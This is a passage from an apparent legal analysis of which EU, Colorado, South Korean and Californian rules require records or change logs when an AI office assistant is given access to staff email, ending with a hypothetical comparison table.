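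Security updates don't normally count as substantial modifications, but Addleshaw Goddard points out an exception that the Commission expanded in the final text. An update may count if it materially alters data flows or adds interfaces that outsiders can reach, in a way the risk assessment didn't foresee. The exception might apply to a vendor that fixed a flaw by sending employees' emails through another company's scanning service.

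These criteria suit added tools much better than a compute threshold does, but they cover only cybersecurity. If access to email made the assistant's summaries of staff disputes less fair, the Cyber Resilience Act would not require anyone to record that.

Orrick notes that the manufacturer must keep its risk assessment and technical documentation up to date even when an update isn't a substantial modification. Versions of a program with different functions enabled count as distinct products, so a vendor that sells the assistant both with and without email access may have two products. It can reuse one risk assessment for both only if the difference doesn't affect their security.

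Anyone else who substantially modifies a product can take on the manufacturer's duties. However, recital 39, which Prighter reproduces, refers to an updated version that someone makes available on the market. An employer that connects mailboxes for its own staff probably does not make anything available on the market. A consultancy that sold a modified assistant could take on the duties, but only for the modified part if the change didn't affect the security of the whole product.

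### Data protection records

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies equally to online and installed assistants. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For staff email, the controller is usually the employer.

Article 30 requires controllers, except some smaller organisations, to keep a record of their processing. The record must include the purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, the recipients, any transfers outside the EU and, where possible, the planned deletion dates and security measures. It doesn't have to name individual tools. If the employer has recorded that the assistant handles "documents written by staff", giving it access to email means adding customers and job applicants who write to the company, and perhaps a new recipient, to the record. Replacing one calendar connector with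 another from the same supplier might not require any change to the record.

Under Article 35, before starting processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, the controller must assess its impact. It must review the assessment when the risk changes. Guidelines from the European data protection authorities list nine warning signs and say that an assessment is necessary in most cases where two are present. Reading staff email could easily involve three: sensitive information such as sick notes, a new technology, and employees, who are in a weak position to refuse. An employer that assessed the assistant only for drafting documents should therefore assess email access before switching it on.

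The GDPR also requires vendors to give customers advance notice of some new tools. A vendor that processes personal data on an employer's behalf needs the employer's written authorisation before it passes the data to another processor. If the authorisation is general, the vendor must announce each new processor in advance so that the employer can object. When the vendor adds a transcription service run by another company, the employer may learn more through this rule than through the AI Act. The rule doesn't require notice when the employer or its staff connect a tool, or when an existing processor rewrites its software.

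The rule of thumb in the Spanish data protection authority's February 2026 guidance on agentic AI, described earlier, shows why the impact assessment should describe a connector's permissions. An assistant that reads email already processes untrusted input, because anyone can write to an employee, and accesses sensitive data, because mailboxes contain confidential material. If it only drafts replies, an employee still decides whether to send them. If an administrator lets it send replies on its own, it also acts autonomously and the rule calls for human oversight, although the entry in the record of processing might still be just "staff email".

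The authority also wants agents' memory kept separate for different users. Before connecting the mailboxes, the employer should therefore test that no information from the finance director's email appears in the assistant's answers to a trainee.

### Colorado's change logs

Of the three laws outside the EU, Colorado's comes closest to requiring a history of changes. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the state's earlier law on high-risk AI and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the new law.

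The law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. Its output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Developers must give deployers instructions for monitoring and human review, along with a description of the technology's intended uses, known limitations and kinds of training data.

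The developer must also notify deployers of "material updates" within a reasonable time. These include changes to default settings that the developer knows, or should know, are likely to materially affect relevant outputs or the stated use. Public release notes are enough if the developer tells each deployer directly that they are available. The developer must keep version identifiers, change logs and these notices for at least three years.

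The vendor of the recruitment agent discussed earlier would probably have to notify employers if it switched on web search by default and the results could affect rankings. It might not have to report the rewritten document reader, because it didn't know about that change and perhaps had no reason to know.

It is harder to tell who must document changes made by customers. Colorado law defines an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that materially alters the system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. A company can become a developer by making such a change to a system the law didn't previously cover. But the law excludes companies that develop and use a system only internally, as well as the original developer if an unaffiliated company changes the system's use. If an employer turned an office assistant into a recruitment tool for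 its own use, there might be no developer required to document the result.

The employer would still be a deployer and would have to keep records for three years after each decision. The law lists version identifiers and change logs among the possible contents. After rejecting an applicant, the employer must explain the technology's role within 30 days and tell the applicant how to request details such as the version number. The employer would be wise to record the connectors too, because a version number may not reflect them.

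Most office assistants will fall outside the law. It excludes tools that individuals use solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review of administrative work. It also excludes systems that give people information in ordinary language, if an acceptable use policy prohibits using them for the decisions listed above and nobody intends, markets or configures them for that purpose. Only the attorney general can enforce the documentation duties, and companies normally get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement.

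### South Korea and California

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It covers companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, including foreign companies whose activities affect Korea's market or users. An employer that only uses an assistant is generally a user under the Act and does not have the duties of those companies.

Companies that supply "high-impact" AI, for purposes such as hiring, lending and health care, must manage its risks, arrange human oversight and keep documents showing the measures they took. They must also be able to explain its results as far as technically possible. A separate duty to manage risks throughout the life cycle applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold set by decree.

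The Korean statute has no equivalent of the AI Act's test for substantial modification. A new tool affects the required documents if it brings the product into a high-impact use or makes the existing risk plan inaccurate. The vendor of an ordinary office assistant must tell users in advance that the product uses generative AI, and can keep the same notice after the assistant gains access to email.

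California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning but not the computing a model uses when it calls a tool. These developers must publish a report on matters such as intended uses and restrictions before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments in the report.

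SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer decides when a modification is large enough to require a new report. The law itself doesn't define "substantially modified". A developer could, for instance, count new tools that let a model control laboratory equipment as a substantial modification, and would then have to follow its own published rule. But the duty concerns the model, and the company that connects it to an employer's email usually isn't a frontier developer, so the duty usually doesn't apply to that company.

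### An office assistant gains access to staff email

Suppose in March 2028 an employer with staff in Germany, Colorado, California and South Korea lets its AI office assistant read their email and draft replies. The assistant's vendor uses another company's model and supplies a desktop app. The vendor added the email connector in an update, and the employer's administrator switched it on. The vendor's terms and marketing exclude recruitment and other decisions about people, and employees approve every reply. The table assumes all the laws apply as planned.

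| Law | Who must keep a record | Effect of email access on the record | What would change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The model's provider | None | Someone trains the model further, using more than a third of the original computing power |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The vendor | The vendor updates the risk assessment, the technical documentation and, if there is a new top-level dependency, the bill of materials. It needs a new conformity assessment if the connector adds risks that the original risk assessment didn't cover. | The vendor offers the assistant only through a browser, which normally puts it outside the Act |
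| GDPR | The employer, with a shorter record for the vendor as its processor | The employer adds the new data, people and any new recipients, and assesses the impact before switching the connector on | The assistant starts sending replies without approval, so the employer has to review the impact assessment |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Nobody, while the assistant only summarises and drafts | None | The employer uses the assistant to score job applicants from their emails |
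| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Nobody has to keep high-impact documents, but the vendor must tell users about the generative AI | None | The vendor offers the assistant for hiring |
| California SB 53 | The model's developer, if it trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None | The developer releases a substantially modified version of the model |
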